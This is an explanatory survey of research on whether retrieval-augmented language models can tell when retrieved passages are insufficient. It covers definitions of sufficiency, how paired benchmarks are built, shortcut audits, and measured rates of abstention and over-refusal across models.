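# Can retrieval-augmented language models tell when their retrieved passages are inadequate?

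## What makes retrieved passages inadequate?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using text that a search step has fetched. Without that text, the model relies on what it learned in training, which papers call "parametric knowledge" because the model's parameters store it. Training stops at some date and seldom covers private files, so this knowledge lacks last week's news and a company's internal documents. RAG puts the missing text in the prompt. But the fetched text may also lack a fact that the answer needs, in which case the system should search again or decline rather than answer.

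*Semantics Delivery Network* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) describes the usual retrieval procedure. A developer splits a collection of documents into chunks, typically a few hundred tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). An encoder, a separate neural network, turns each chunk into a vector, or list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. The encoder also turns each incoming question into a vector. A nearest-neighbour search then finds the *k* chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's, and those chunks go into the prompt with the question.

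A nearest-neighbour search always returns its top *k* chunks, even when the answer is nowhere in the index, because some chunk is always the closest. It has no equivalent of the miss that a web cache reports when it looks up an exact address and the page is absent.

The search gives each chunk a similarity score, and many developers have the system decline to answer when the best score falls below a threshold, but this score is a poor warning of a failed search. Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, ran eleven retrievers on 28 datasets and checked how well the top score separates searches that found at least one relevant document from searches that found none. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance. Where matching by topic was enough, the top score worked tolerably well for some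 retrievers (0.754 for one). On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries take some reasoning, every retriever scored between 0.520 and 0.611. The gap between the best score and the *k*-th best works somewhat better, but even a perfect signal of this kind would only show that the search had found at least one relevant document, which may be far from enough to answer the question.

RAGAS and ARES, two popular evaluation tools, score the retrieved passages and the answer based on them. *Re:CAP* (2026) points out that they cannot detect what the search missed. In its example, an assistant answers a question about a central bank's announcement using the policy statement and the lead news story, but the search misses the updated projections and recorded dissents in the same collection.

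### Relevance and sufficiency

A passage is relevant if it is about the question, and sufficient if a reader could answer the question from it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates the difference with a trivia question about which famous laboratory housed room 404, the room that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. One passage places the room at CERN. Another is very relevant but insufficient, because it only explains what a 404 error is and lists its usual causes, such as mistyped addresses and deleted pages.

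Similarity search has trouble distinguishing a passage that contains the answer from one that only resembles it. In *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built groups of near-identical tables in which only one table holds the answer to a given query. One query was about which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. The table with the answer scored 0.88, while another table in the group scored 0.89, apparently because it contained the figure "14 days", which is close in meaning to "two weeks" but belonged to the wrong period. Across the benchmark, the best retriever ranked a table from the right group first for 67.0% of queries but the table with the answer first for only 18.2%, roughly what picking at random within the right group would give. Because the tables were built to be confusable, these figures are weak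 evidence of how often ordinary searches go wrong.

### A definition of sufficient evidence

Passages are sufficient evidence if a careful reader could derive a definite answer from them without adding missing facts. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gave this idea the form that later work builds on. A question *Q* and a context *C*, the set of passages, have sufficient context if and only if some answer *A′* would be plausible for *Q* given what *C* contains. A plausible answer here is one of the right sort, so a question about a birthplace needs a place.

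Because the definition only requires that an answer *A′* exist, a system can apply the test while it is running, without knowing the correct answer. Passages can therefore be sufficient even if they support a wrong answer. Joren and colleagues accept this deliberately, partly because benchmark answer keys contain errors too.

The definition also excludes inferring links that are not in the text. A passage that gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother does not establish where Bob was born. The passages are sufficient if they also state that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

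A passage can be inadequate because it is ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas. It would be enough with an added sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille over the weekend. Joren and colleagues treat ambiguous questions differently. Suppose the question is what sport Mia plays, and one passage describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball while another describes a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They count these passages as sufficient because the passages contain an answer for whichever Mia is meant.

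On its own, the formal sentence is less strict than these examples. "France" is surely a plausible answer given only that Ali lives in Paris, but the accompanying text rules it out because it requires a definitive answer and counts incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory passages as insufficient. The train to Marseille helps only a reader who already knows some geography, so "without adding missing facts" must allow some background knowledge. Separating common knowledge from missing facts takes judgement, and two careful raters could disagree about a borderline case.

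Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, propose a stricter version that leaves less to the rater. They break a question into the facts it requires and write rules for which facts can be derived from which others. For example, determining which of two films came out first requires both release dates, and determining when somebody's mother died requires identifying the mother and then finding her date of death. The evidence is sufficient if applying these rules repeatedly to the facts stated in the passages produces the answer. Passages that mention every person and film in the question but omit a required date are therefore insufficient.

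The two definitions treat conflicting passages differently, so the same passages can carry different labels in different studies. If one passage gives 1994 as a film's release year and an added passage gives 1995, the contradiction can make the evidence insufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition. Under Zhang and Sun's definition, the conflict may be a reason not to answer, but the evidence is still sufficient, and adding passages can never make it insufficient.

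### Support for a given answer, and truth

Sufficiency is easy to confuse with entailment, which is whether the passages support a particular answer. *SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) addresses entailment, classifying each combination of question, answer and passages as supported, refuted or insufficient. If a system answers "Bell Labs" to the question about room 404 and the passage places the room at CERN, the passage refutes the answer but is still sufficient for the question. Passages that entail some answer to the question are sufficient, but sufficient passages need not entail the answer being checked, or even the one in the answer key, which may have been written with a different person of the same name in mind.

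Passages can be sufficient to answer a question and still be wrong. Rashtchian and Juan mention a benchmark question about how many food allergens must appear on labels in the United States. The answer has been nine since sesame was added in 2023. An older article that lists eight, with no sign of its age, would give a careful reader a definite but outdated answer. No test of sufficiency will catch this error, because none of the definitions requires passages to be true.

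### Three ways of falling short

Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) distinguish three situations in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* and illustrate them all with the question "When was Parasite's director born?" This is a multi-hop question, which means that answering it requires chaining two or more facts. Each link in the chain is a hop, and the intermediate fact that joins one hop to the next is the bridge fact. Here, the bridge fact is that Bong Joon-ho directed the film. One passage contains the bridge fact, a second gives 1969 as Bong's year of birth, and a third reports that *Parasite* won an award in 2019. The first two together are sufficient to answer the question.

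If the second passage is removed or replaced with the third, the remaining passages are relevant but don't cover part of the question. If the prompt includes the award passage, a model could mistake the year in it for the answer.

Passages can also be on topic but not contain the answer. For example, if the question were *where* the director was born, the first two passages would mention the film, the director and the birth, but not the birthplace.

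In the third situation, the needed facts are spread over several passages, so no single passage is sufficient but the full set is. This causes trouble when the search retrieves only some of those passages, or when a checker grades passages one at a time. Qiu and colleagues note that a checker that relies on the best single passage will approve an answer even when the evidence for a step in the reasoning is missing, while one that averages over passages can miss a decisive contradiction because the other passages are neutral.

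Retrieved passages may also each look relevant but fail to fit together. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) uses a question about which country gained independence when the Cold War began. The supporting facts are that the Cold War began in 1947 and that India became independent in 1947. Without the first fact, the next best match is a passage about a different war, which began in 1950. A model that looks separately for "a war starting" and "a country becoming independent" finds both and still answers India, while a model that connects the two would detect that the years disagree.

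Inadequate passages are common even in standard test sets. Joren and colleagues used a language model to label passages and found them insufficient for 55.4% of the questions they sampled from MuSiQue, a multi-hop benchmark, even though they sampled only questions that its makers class as answerable. The share was about 23% for FreshQA, where people had picked the source pages by hand.

### Outcomes and measures

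Given a question and some passages, a system can answer rightly, answer wrongly or abstain, which means declining to answer, for instance by replying that the passages do not contain the answer. Each outcome can occur with sufficient or insufficient evidence. Suppose a system faces 100 questions, with these invented results:

| | Sufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 45 | 8 |
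| Wrong answer | 5 | 12 |
| Abstention | 10 | 20 |

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, here 70 of 100, or 70%. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are right, here 53 of 70, or about 76%. Risk is the share that are wrong, about 24%. These measures don't depend on whether the evidence was sufficient, which the table's columns show. The system answered 20 of the 40 questions for which it had insufficient evidence. It also abstained on 10 of the 60 questions for which it had sufficient evidence, an error called over-refusal.

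Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, should be considered together with selective accuracy, the share of those answers that are right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, compare a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Out of 2,000 questions, the first gives 99 right answers and 1 wrong one, and the second gives 1,440 right and 160 wrong. Neither the number of errors nor the number of right answers is enough to determine which model is better at choosing when to abstain. A fair comparison holds coverage fixed, because the second model might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

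Zhang and colleagues define "risk" differently from Qiu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues count wrong answers, while Qiu and colleagues count answers that the evidence does not support, whether or not they are right. In the table above, eight answers are right but were given on insufficient evidence. Counting them as failures, as Qiu and colleagues would, raises the risk from 24% to 36%, assuming that the sufficient passages are accurate.

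Some methods give no answer, only a score for how sufficient the passages look. Chen and colleagues evaluate these methods by pairwise accuracy, which is how often the scorer ranks the sufficient version of an example above an insufficient version, with ties counting as half. Suppose a scorer gives the two good *Parasite* passages a score of 0.8 and three insufficient variants 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. It has one win, one tie and one loss, so its accuracy is 1.5 out of 3, or 0.5, which is no better than chance. Pairwise accuracy tests only ranking, so a deployed system still needs a threshold below which it declines to answer.

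### Judging, knowing and acting

A single response depends on three things that need separate evidence: whether the model judges the passages correctly, whether it knows the answer without them, and whether it acts on its judgement.

To get a judgement of whether the passages are adequate, researchers can ask the model for a self-rating, a score or label that it assigns to its passages or to its own answer. These two ratings may disagree. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the model's internal activations, to look for a judgement that the output does not show. Or they can use a sufficiency judge, a separate model or scorer that sees only the question and the passages. To test whether the model knows the answer, they usually ask the question closed-book, with no passages supplied. To measure action, they check whether the model abstains or,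 if it is a search agent (a model that issues its own searches over several steps), whether it searches again before answering.

How much the second question matters depends on what the system is for. Joren and colleagues describe the ideal as a right answer whenever the passages and the model's memory together contain enough information, and abstention otherwise. By that standard, a model that sees only the passage naming Bong Joon-ho and replies "1969" has done well. Chen and colleagues treat sufficiency as a property of the question and the passages, regardless of what the model remembers. By their standard, the evidence was inadequate and the correct answer obscured this. The first view seems reasonable for film trivia, but not for a question about the current terms of a contract, where the model's memory can only be outdated or invented. In both cases, the reply alone doesn't show whether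 the model noticed the gap and filled it from memory, noticed it and guessed, or never noticed it.

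## How can one test whether a model notices that evidence is missing?

A model that declines to answer from insufficient passages may have noticed the gap, or it may decline most questions whatever the passages contain. A test therefore has to include sufficient passages too. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which about half of the test questions have no answer in the accompanying paragraph. A system that always abstained would score 48.9 out of 100, while the best model in the paper scored 66.3.

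A test that mixes examples with sufficient and insufficient passages can mislead if the two kinds also differ in other ways. If the insufficient passages are shorter, for instance, a model can identify them by length. Researchers therefore build matched pairs, using either the same question with sufficient and insufficient passages, or the same passages with a question they answer and one they don't. If the model responds differently to the two examples in a pair, the question or passages they share can't explain the difference.

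The examples also have to be scored in pairs. In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) give a model credit for a pair only if it judges both halves correctly. A model that calls everything sufficient is right on half of the single examples but scores zero on the pairs, and a model that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs right. A model they trained on the questions alone necessarily scored zero on the pairs, because the question is the same in both halves.

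Pairwise accuracy, the measure that Chen and colleagues use, also compares only examples from the same group. Suppose a scorer gives every geography example 0.9 and every sport example 0.2. If most of the geography examples happen to be sufficient, the scorer looks good when all examples are pooled. But it ties on every pair within a group, so its pairwise accuracy is 0.5.

### Building the insufficient half

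Deletion removes a passage needed to answer the question, such as the one with Bong Joon-ho's year of birth in the *Parasite* example. But it also shrinks the set of passages, so a scorer could do well by labeling small sets insufficient.

Chen and colleagues take their deletion pairs from NeoQA, where the number of articles varies so widely (from one to 120) that it is a poor guide to whether the evidence is sufficient. For *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent 15 news timelines of ten events each, with fictional people and organisations, and write 1,800 articles about them. Each event is a list of one-sentence facts, and each article covers a known selection of them, so a program can find and withhold every article that contains a needed fact.

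Because the news is invented, no model can remember it from training, but a model can still guess. Glockner and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a sample of questions with four possible answers and no articles. It chose correctly for 53.6% of the multi-hop questions, against 25% by chance, but for only 24.4% of the questions about how many days passed between two events. They found no obvious giveaways in the wording and suspect that a language model assigns the right answer a higher probability because a similar model wrote it. So when a model answers a NeoQA question correctly with an article missing, it may have guessed rather than worked the answer out from the remaining articles.

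Substitution replaces a needed passage with an unhelpful one, called a distractor, so the number of passages stays the same. Chen and colleagues do this with HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023) says that each question in the usual version comes with ten passages, two of which support the answer, and that about 80% of the questions involve a bridge fact. Chen and colleagues replace one supporting passage with a passage from another question. They make two insufficient versions of each example, one with a randomly chosen distractor and one with a distractor whose title shares a word with the removed passage's title. They then shuffle the passages so that position does not reveal which one is the distractor.

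MuSiQue includes versions of its questions with paragraphs that are insufficient to answer them. Trivedi and colleagues built each question by chaining two to four simple ones. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" combines a question about who the first president was (Sam Nujoma) with one about who succeeded Nujoma (Hifikepunye Pohamba). Each question has 20 paragraphs. For the unanswerable version, they pick one of the simple questions at random and rebuild the paragraphs so that none contains its answer. If they pick the question about the first president, the name Sam Nujoma cannot appear in any of them.

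This is more thorough than deleting a single passage, but it often removes the final answer too. Chen and colleagues kept only the MuSiQue pairs in which the answer's wording appears in both halves, which left 1,796 of 8,000. In most of the other pairs, a model that already remembers the answer could presumably tell the halves apart by checking whether it appears in the passages.

A question swap keeps the passages and changes the question. SQuAD 2.0 has both answerable and unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write the unanswerable ones. Each had to be about the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a decoy, something of the right type to be mistaken for the answer. One paragraph on conservation law mentions "a 1937 treaty" on whaling without naming it, and also mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A worker asked for the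 name of the treaty, and a careless reader might give the name of the act. About half of the wrong answers that both people and models gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the workers' decoys.

Ferguson, Gardner and colleagues (2020) built the remaining dataset, *IIRC*, without starting from sufficient examples. They showed crowdworkers a Wikipedia paragraph with its links but not the linked articles, and asked for questions that those articles ought to answer. Other workers then looked for the answers and found none for about 30% of the questions. One question was who was mayor of New York when a certain ship moved to the Genoa–New York route, but the linked article named only the current mayor. These gaps are closer to the ones real users run into, because the people writing the questions did not know what the articles contained. The comparison is looser, though, because Chen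 and colleagues pair answerable and unanswerable questions about the same starting paragraph, so the question and the passages can both differ within a pair.

Chen and colleagues also built pairs of passage sets from real searches. They ran two retrievers on each question, one matching words and the other comparing vectors, and kept the 3,149 cases in which only one found all the supporting passages. Each set contains five passages. These pairs still allow a shortcut, since always choosing the vector search's results would score 0.796 on HotpotQA.

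### Shortcuts that give the label away

In their September 2026 paper, Chen and colleagues checked how well a scorer could do on these pairs without judging sufficiency. They tried four cues:

- the number of passages;
- a simple word-based classifier trained on the questions alone;
- the same kind of classifier trained on the passages alone;
- minimum word coverage.

They computed minimum word coverage by finding the share of the question's words that each passage contains, weighting rarer words more heavily, and taking the lowest share in the set. They also repeated the two passage-based tests after adding the same 20 passages to both sides. The table gives each cue's pairwise accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and anything lower means the cue is wrong more often than right.

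| Dataset | Number of passages | Question alone | Minimum coverage | Minimum coverage, 20 added | Passages alone | Passages alone, 20 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.607 | 0.577 | 0.535 | 0.500 | 0.484 |
| IIRC | 0.891 | 0.691 | 0.248 | 0.500 | 0.839 | 0.665 |
| NeoQA | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.568 | 0.515 |
| HotpotQA | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.941 | 0.510 | 0.763 | 0.743 |
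| MuSiQue | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.502 | 0.759 | 0.768 |
| New Wikipedia articles | 0.500 | 0.656 | 0.939 | 0.544 | 0.500 | 0.490 |

Many of the 0.500 scores follow from the design. If both examples in a pair have the same question, the question alone cannot distinguish them, and neither can passages they share. IIRC holds neither the question nor the passages fixed, and either one alone predicts the label.

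Using SQuAD 2.0, Chen and colleagues counted how many of a question's words appeared in the passage. This count separated answerable questions from unrelated ones with an accuracy of 0.993, but its accuracy was only 0.573 when people had written the unanswerable questions about the passage. An older study that made its insufficient examples by pairing questions with unrelated passages therefore tested little more than whether a model can spot a change of topic. Rajpurkar and colleagues saw signs of this in 2018. Their best model scored 83.0 when they made unanswerable examples by pairing questions with other paragraphs from the same article, but 67.6 on the questions people wrote.

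Having a language model write the unanswerable questions does not necessarily solve the problem. For the set in the last row of the table, Chen and colleagues had a model write questions from Wikipedia articles created after July 2026. The model made some questions unanswerable by inserting a name that the passage lacks, which is probably why word coverage scores 0.939. A classifier given only the questions scores 0.656, even after three rounds of discarding the most predictable groups.

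Counting the passages is enough to score 0.891 on IIRC, probably because workers who found an answer also marked the text that supported it, and had nothing to mark when a question was unanswerable. A good score on IIRC is therefore weak evidence that a model judges whether the passages are sufficient, unless the examples being compared have the same number of passages. When Chen and colleagues kept only the 414 pairs with equal numbers of passages, the accuracy of their own scorer, RINSE, fell from 0.926 to 0.773.

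The HotpotQA figures are harder to interpret. Minimum coverage scores 0.941 because the distractor is usually the passage least related to the question. It contains a median of 4.6% of the question's weighted words, against 44.8% for the passage it replaced. Adding 20 passages to both sides lowers the cue's accuracy to 0.510, because one of the added passages is then usually the least related on both sides. But the classifier that gets only the passages still scores 0.743, so something about the altered sets remains recognisable. Chen and colleagues do not identify what it is. On MuSiQue, the same classifier does slightly better with the added passages than without them.

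This leftover cue matters most for detectors trained on the same kind of pair, including probes, because they can learn the pattern from the training examples. A model that is only prompted has had no such training, although it could still use an obvious cue such as an off-topic passage. The audit also matters more for high scores than for low ones, because a high score may come from a shortcut, while a model that scores low on pairs with an easy shortcut has failed to use the shortcut too.

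Removing one cue can leave another in place. When Chen and colleagues compared only NeoQA sets with equal numbers of supporting articles, the sufficient set was still the smaller one in 831 of 832 pairs.

### Rewriting answerable examples

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, take a different approach. They start with questions that leading models answer correctly from the given passages, and have language models rewrite the question or the passages to introduce a defect. There are 100 starting questions with short answers from Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia, and another 100 from GaRAGe, where each question comes with several documents. A catalogue of 176 instructions tells the models what to change. It covers six kinds of defect:

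| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | revenue is both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | the question asks for a chief executive whom the passages don't name |
| False premise | the question assumes a "Mars division" that does not exist |
| Wrong level of detail | the question asks for a city's average income, and the passages give two people's salaries |
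| Opinion or prediction | the question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the passages give their dimensions |

Each kind of defect comes in three intensities. A competent model should still answer at low intensity but refuse at medium and high intensity. The low-intensity examples serve the same purpose as the sufficient half of a pair, because a model that refuses whenever it detects any defect will get them wrong.

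Several language models write the altered examples, and each model then checks every example against seven criteria. Muhamed and colleagues keep an example only if all the models approve it. They had reason to be this strict, because on the Natural Questions examples, models approved an average of 91.0% of their own work but 82.1% of the others', and some pairs of models agreed barely more often than chance. An expert then checked 180 examples from each finished set and passed 93.1% from Natural Questions and 88.3% from GaRAGe. Unanimous approval cannot catch a mistake that all the models share, and the expert's checks suggest that perhaps one example in ten is still faulty.

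The range of defects is the main attraction here, but it also makes an overall score hard to apply to missing evidence. Only one of the six kinds is missing information in the plain sense, and it was among the two that models found hardest to write well. For some questions about beauty, no further search could help. Contradictory passages are insufficient under some definitions but not others. Muhamed and colleagues also count a refusal as correct only if the model gives the right reason for it. A model that notices something is wrong but reports missing information instead of ambiguity gets no credit, so their refusal accuracy understates how often models notice a problem. (Even the best model's refusal accuracy was only 73.0% on the Natural Questions set.)

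### When the label is wrong

All of these tests depend on correct labels. An example labelled insufficient may be sufficient if another passage supplies the deleted fact. This is a particular risk when researchers delete the passages that annotators marked as supporting, since the annotators may not have marked every passage that supports the answer. MuSiQue's rule that the intermediate answer must not appear anywhere in the passages guards against this, though a search for exact wording could miss a nickname or a paraphrase.

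Human checks suggest that such errors are fairly rare. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions and found that 7% were answerable. One of MuSiQue's creators checked 50 random examples and agreed with 45 of the labels. For NeoQA, Glockner and colleagues discarded 42.5% of the questions because GPT-4o could not answer them from the facts that were supposed to be enough. At least two of three human annotators then agreed with the reference answer, which could be "unanswerable", for 94% of 350 examples. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, so some of these cases are hard for people too.

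Chen and colleagues add passages in their audit, which could also supply a missing fact by accident. Their automatic screen flagged at most 8.3% of the insufficient examples as possibly affected, and excluding those examples changed no result by more than 0.002.

The opposite error, where an "answerable" example lacks the evidence, may be more common, but the main estimate, Joren and colleagues' 55.4% for MuSiQue, is doubtful. The labels came from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had matched human labels for 93% of 115 test examples. None of those examples came from MuSiQue, whose chains of up to four hops across 20 paragraphs may well be harder to judge.

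The 55.4% estimate also fits poorly with the check reported in the MuSiQue paper, where the checker disagreed with 5 of 50 labels. About 25 of those 50 random examples should have been answerable. If 55.4% of those 25 had lacked the evidence, the checker should have disagreed with about 14 of their labels. Fifty examples is a small sample, and someone who helped build the dataset may read its terse questions more generously than an outsider would. Still, the true share is probably well below 55.4%. Part of the gap may arise because Joren and colleagues require a definite answer, while MuSiQue's question writers were encouraged to leave some inferences implicit.

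The share can also vary within one benchmark. Using the same judge on HotpotQA, Joren and colleagues found sufficient passages for over 88% of the training questions but only 44% of the development questions, which researchers normally use for testing. They had retrieved the HotpotQA passages themselves, so these figures reflect their search more than the benchmark's own passages. Researchers who treat every "answerable" question as having sufficient evidence would therefore count many justified abstentions as over-refusals.

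Wrong labels also limit how well a perfect judge can score. If both halves of a pair are really sufficient, or both insufficient, there is no correct ranking, and the judge will match the labels about half the time. When this is true of a share *e* of the pairs, the judge's expected pairwise accuracy is 1 − *e*/2, or 0.95 if 10% of pairs are affected. For MuSiQue, it would be about 0.72 if Joren and colleagues' figure were right and the unanswerable versions were all truly insufficient.

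## Do models decline when the passages fall short?

In 2024, some large models abstained much less with retrieved passages than without them. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions closed-book but 52% with passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. They suggest that any context makes a model more confident, so it guesses where it would otherwise have declined.

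These rates cover every question, including those with sufficient passages, on which a model should abstain less. Gemini's figures appear to come from FreshQA, where 22.6% of the questions had insufficient passages. A system that declined exactly those questions would have a 22.6% abstention rate, so Gemini's 18.6% is not alarming in itself. Claude's 52% probably comes from another dataset, because Claude answered about 64% of the FreshQA questions correctly when it had passages.

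In a smaller, more informative test in the same paper, Joren and colleagues ran five models on the 115 hand-labelled examples, of which 63 had sufficient evidence and 52 did not.

| Model | Abstained, sufficient evidence | Abstained, insufficient evidence | Wrong answer, insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
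| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 3.2% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Every model abstained far more often when the evidence was insufficient, so the passages affected the decision. But the models still answered between 27% and 50% of those questions, and most of these answers were wrong for every model except GPT-4o. With only 52 examples, each one changes a model's rate by about two percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. The answer prompt that the paper prints for these models asks for an answer based only on the search results, requires the response to end with "The answer is:", and does not mention declining.

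The most dramatic result from this work is for Gemma, the smallest of the main models in the study. Rashtchian and Juan report that its wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Chen and colleagues repeat these figures without naming the model, which makes them look like a general result.

The paper doesn't name the dataset, but it was probably MuSiQue. Of the 500 MuSiQue questions sampled, 277 had insufficient passages, and 183 wrong answers out of 277 would be 66.1%. The dataset can't be HotpotQA, because Gemma correctly answered 37.9% of the HotpotQA questions with insufficient passages, so at most 62.1% of its answers could be wrong.

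The 10.2% also covers the whole dataset, while the 66.1% covers only the questions with insufficient passages, which may be harder. Even with sufficient passages, Gemma got only 23.3% of the MuSiQue questions right, so it presumably made few errors without passages because it usually declined. The rise is large enough that the passages probably made Gemma guess more. But this is one fairly small model on difficult multi-hop questions, and its error rate on the 52 hand-labelled examples was about half as high.

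### Models with explicit permission to decline

Chen and colleagues tried an obvious remedy, which was to tell the model to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. They tested 12 open models with between 135 million and 32 billion parameters, each on 300 sufficient and 300 insufficient examples drawn evenly from the six datasets in the cue audit. The last column below is the share of insufficient examples that a model declined minus the share of sufficient examples it declined. A model that declined without regard to the evidence would score zero.

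| Model | Declined, insufficient evidence | Declined, sufficient evidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.3% | 12.7% | 5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 17.3% | 3.0% | 14.3 |
| Falcon3-7B | 32.0% | 16.3% | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46.3% | 29.7% | 16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.7% | 13.3% | 22.4 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 32.0% | 7.7% | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7% | 11.3% | 27.4 |
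| Qwen3-4B | 44.7% | 16.0% | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.3% | 27.0% | 32.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.3% | 11.7% | 39.6 |
| Phi-4 | 60.0% | 18.3% | 41.7 |

Even with the instruction, the models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the insufficient examples and declined up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones. Qwen3-14B declined more of the insufficient examples than Qwen3-32B, but it also declined more than twice as many of the sufficient ones, so it was mostly just more likely to decline in general. The difference between a model's decline rates on insufficient and sufficient examples is a fairer measure, and within the Qwen3 family it mostly increases with model size.

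Two limits in the test may have lowered these scores. The models had at most 24 tokens for an answer, which left no room to reason through a chain of facts. Chen and colleagues also capped the passages at 1,600 characters, at least when they timed the answers. If the cap removed the evidence from some examples labeled "sufficient", some of the refusals counted as errors were correct.

Muhamed and colleagues tested larger models on the rewritten questions of RefusalBench. They prompted each model either to answer or to reply with a code for the kind of defect it had found, such as a contradiction or missing information. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy with a single document (73.0%) but scored 36.1% with ten passages, where the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. Wrong answers made up less than 3.4% of responses on the ten-passage set. The models mainly failed by answering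 when they should have refused.

GPT-4o lost much of its score by giving the wrong code. It failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the single-document cases where it should have, but its accuracy at naming the defect was 54.1%. Models often defaulted to the code for missing information, which made up a quarter of all responses on the single-document set. Missing information was also among the defects they handled best, while they almost never recognised a mismatch in the level of detail. This is mildly encouraging for RAG, where missing information is the usual problem, though a model could also do well on that category by giving every defect the same code.

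GPT-4o had a low rate of missed refusals, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. Those questions were the low-intensity rewrites, so its over-refusal rate on ordinary questions could be much lower, as it was on the hand-labelled examples (4.8%). A prompt with a list of reasons to refuse may also encourage refusals.

Models with higher rates of wrongful refusal tended to have lower rates of missed refusal (correlation −0.78). Much of the difference between models is therefore in how readily they refuse, rather than in how well they tell which questions they can answer.

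### When retrieval makes models abstain more

In a newer and larger test, models abstained more often on unanswerable questions with passages than without them. *DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) has 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The search covered the game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, and each unanswerable question asked for a fact from a page created after that date. If a model's training also ended before then, it could not get the fact from memory or from the search.

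One question describes a player jumping a horse over a fence and asks how many armour points copper horse armour would provide. The answer is 4, but the searchable wiki pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour. Gemma 4 31B noted the omission and declined to answer. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without passages, gave 8. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour is "not a recognized item" and so would provide 0 points.

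Thakur and colleagues call Qwen's response a premise denial and do not count it as a correct abstention. An item missing from an old copy of the wiki may still exist, and the person asking may well have just seen it in the game. A correct abstention has to admit that the information is missing, without denying that the item exists or guessing an answer. A language model sorted the responses into abstentions, denials and answers. On 70 responses, its labels matched the majority of three human annotators 96% of the time.

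They tested 27 models, 13 of them both with and without "thinking" (reasoning at length before answering), for a total of 40 configurations. Each answered every question under three conditions: with no passages, with five passages from one search, and with a repeated search in which the model could ask for up to two more rounds. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions: no passages | One search | Repeated search | Abstained on answerable questions: no passages | One search |
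|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% | 24.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17.7% | 73.7% | 66.0% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.0% | 87.7% | 84.0% | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B, thinking | 0.5% | 15.6% | 12.8% | 1.8% | 0.1% |
| Mean of all 40 | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% | 9.4% | 2.7% |

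A single search significantly raised the rate of correct abstention in 38 of the 40 configurations. Models also declined fewer of the answerable questions after the search, so the improvement was not just general caution. Most models rarely declined answerable questions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking, which had the highest rate of correct abstention, declined 21.3% of them. When asked which mob (creature) would make an attacking cave spider run away, it replied that the context did not contain the answer, even though the top passage said that cave spiders "are scared of armadillos".

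Some abstentions on answerable questions were justified, because the search missed the passage with the answer for 9% of them. The closed models tested were smaller, cheaper ones from OpenAI and Google, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, so the rates may not hold for those companies' largest models.

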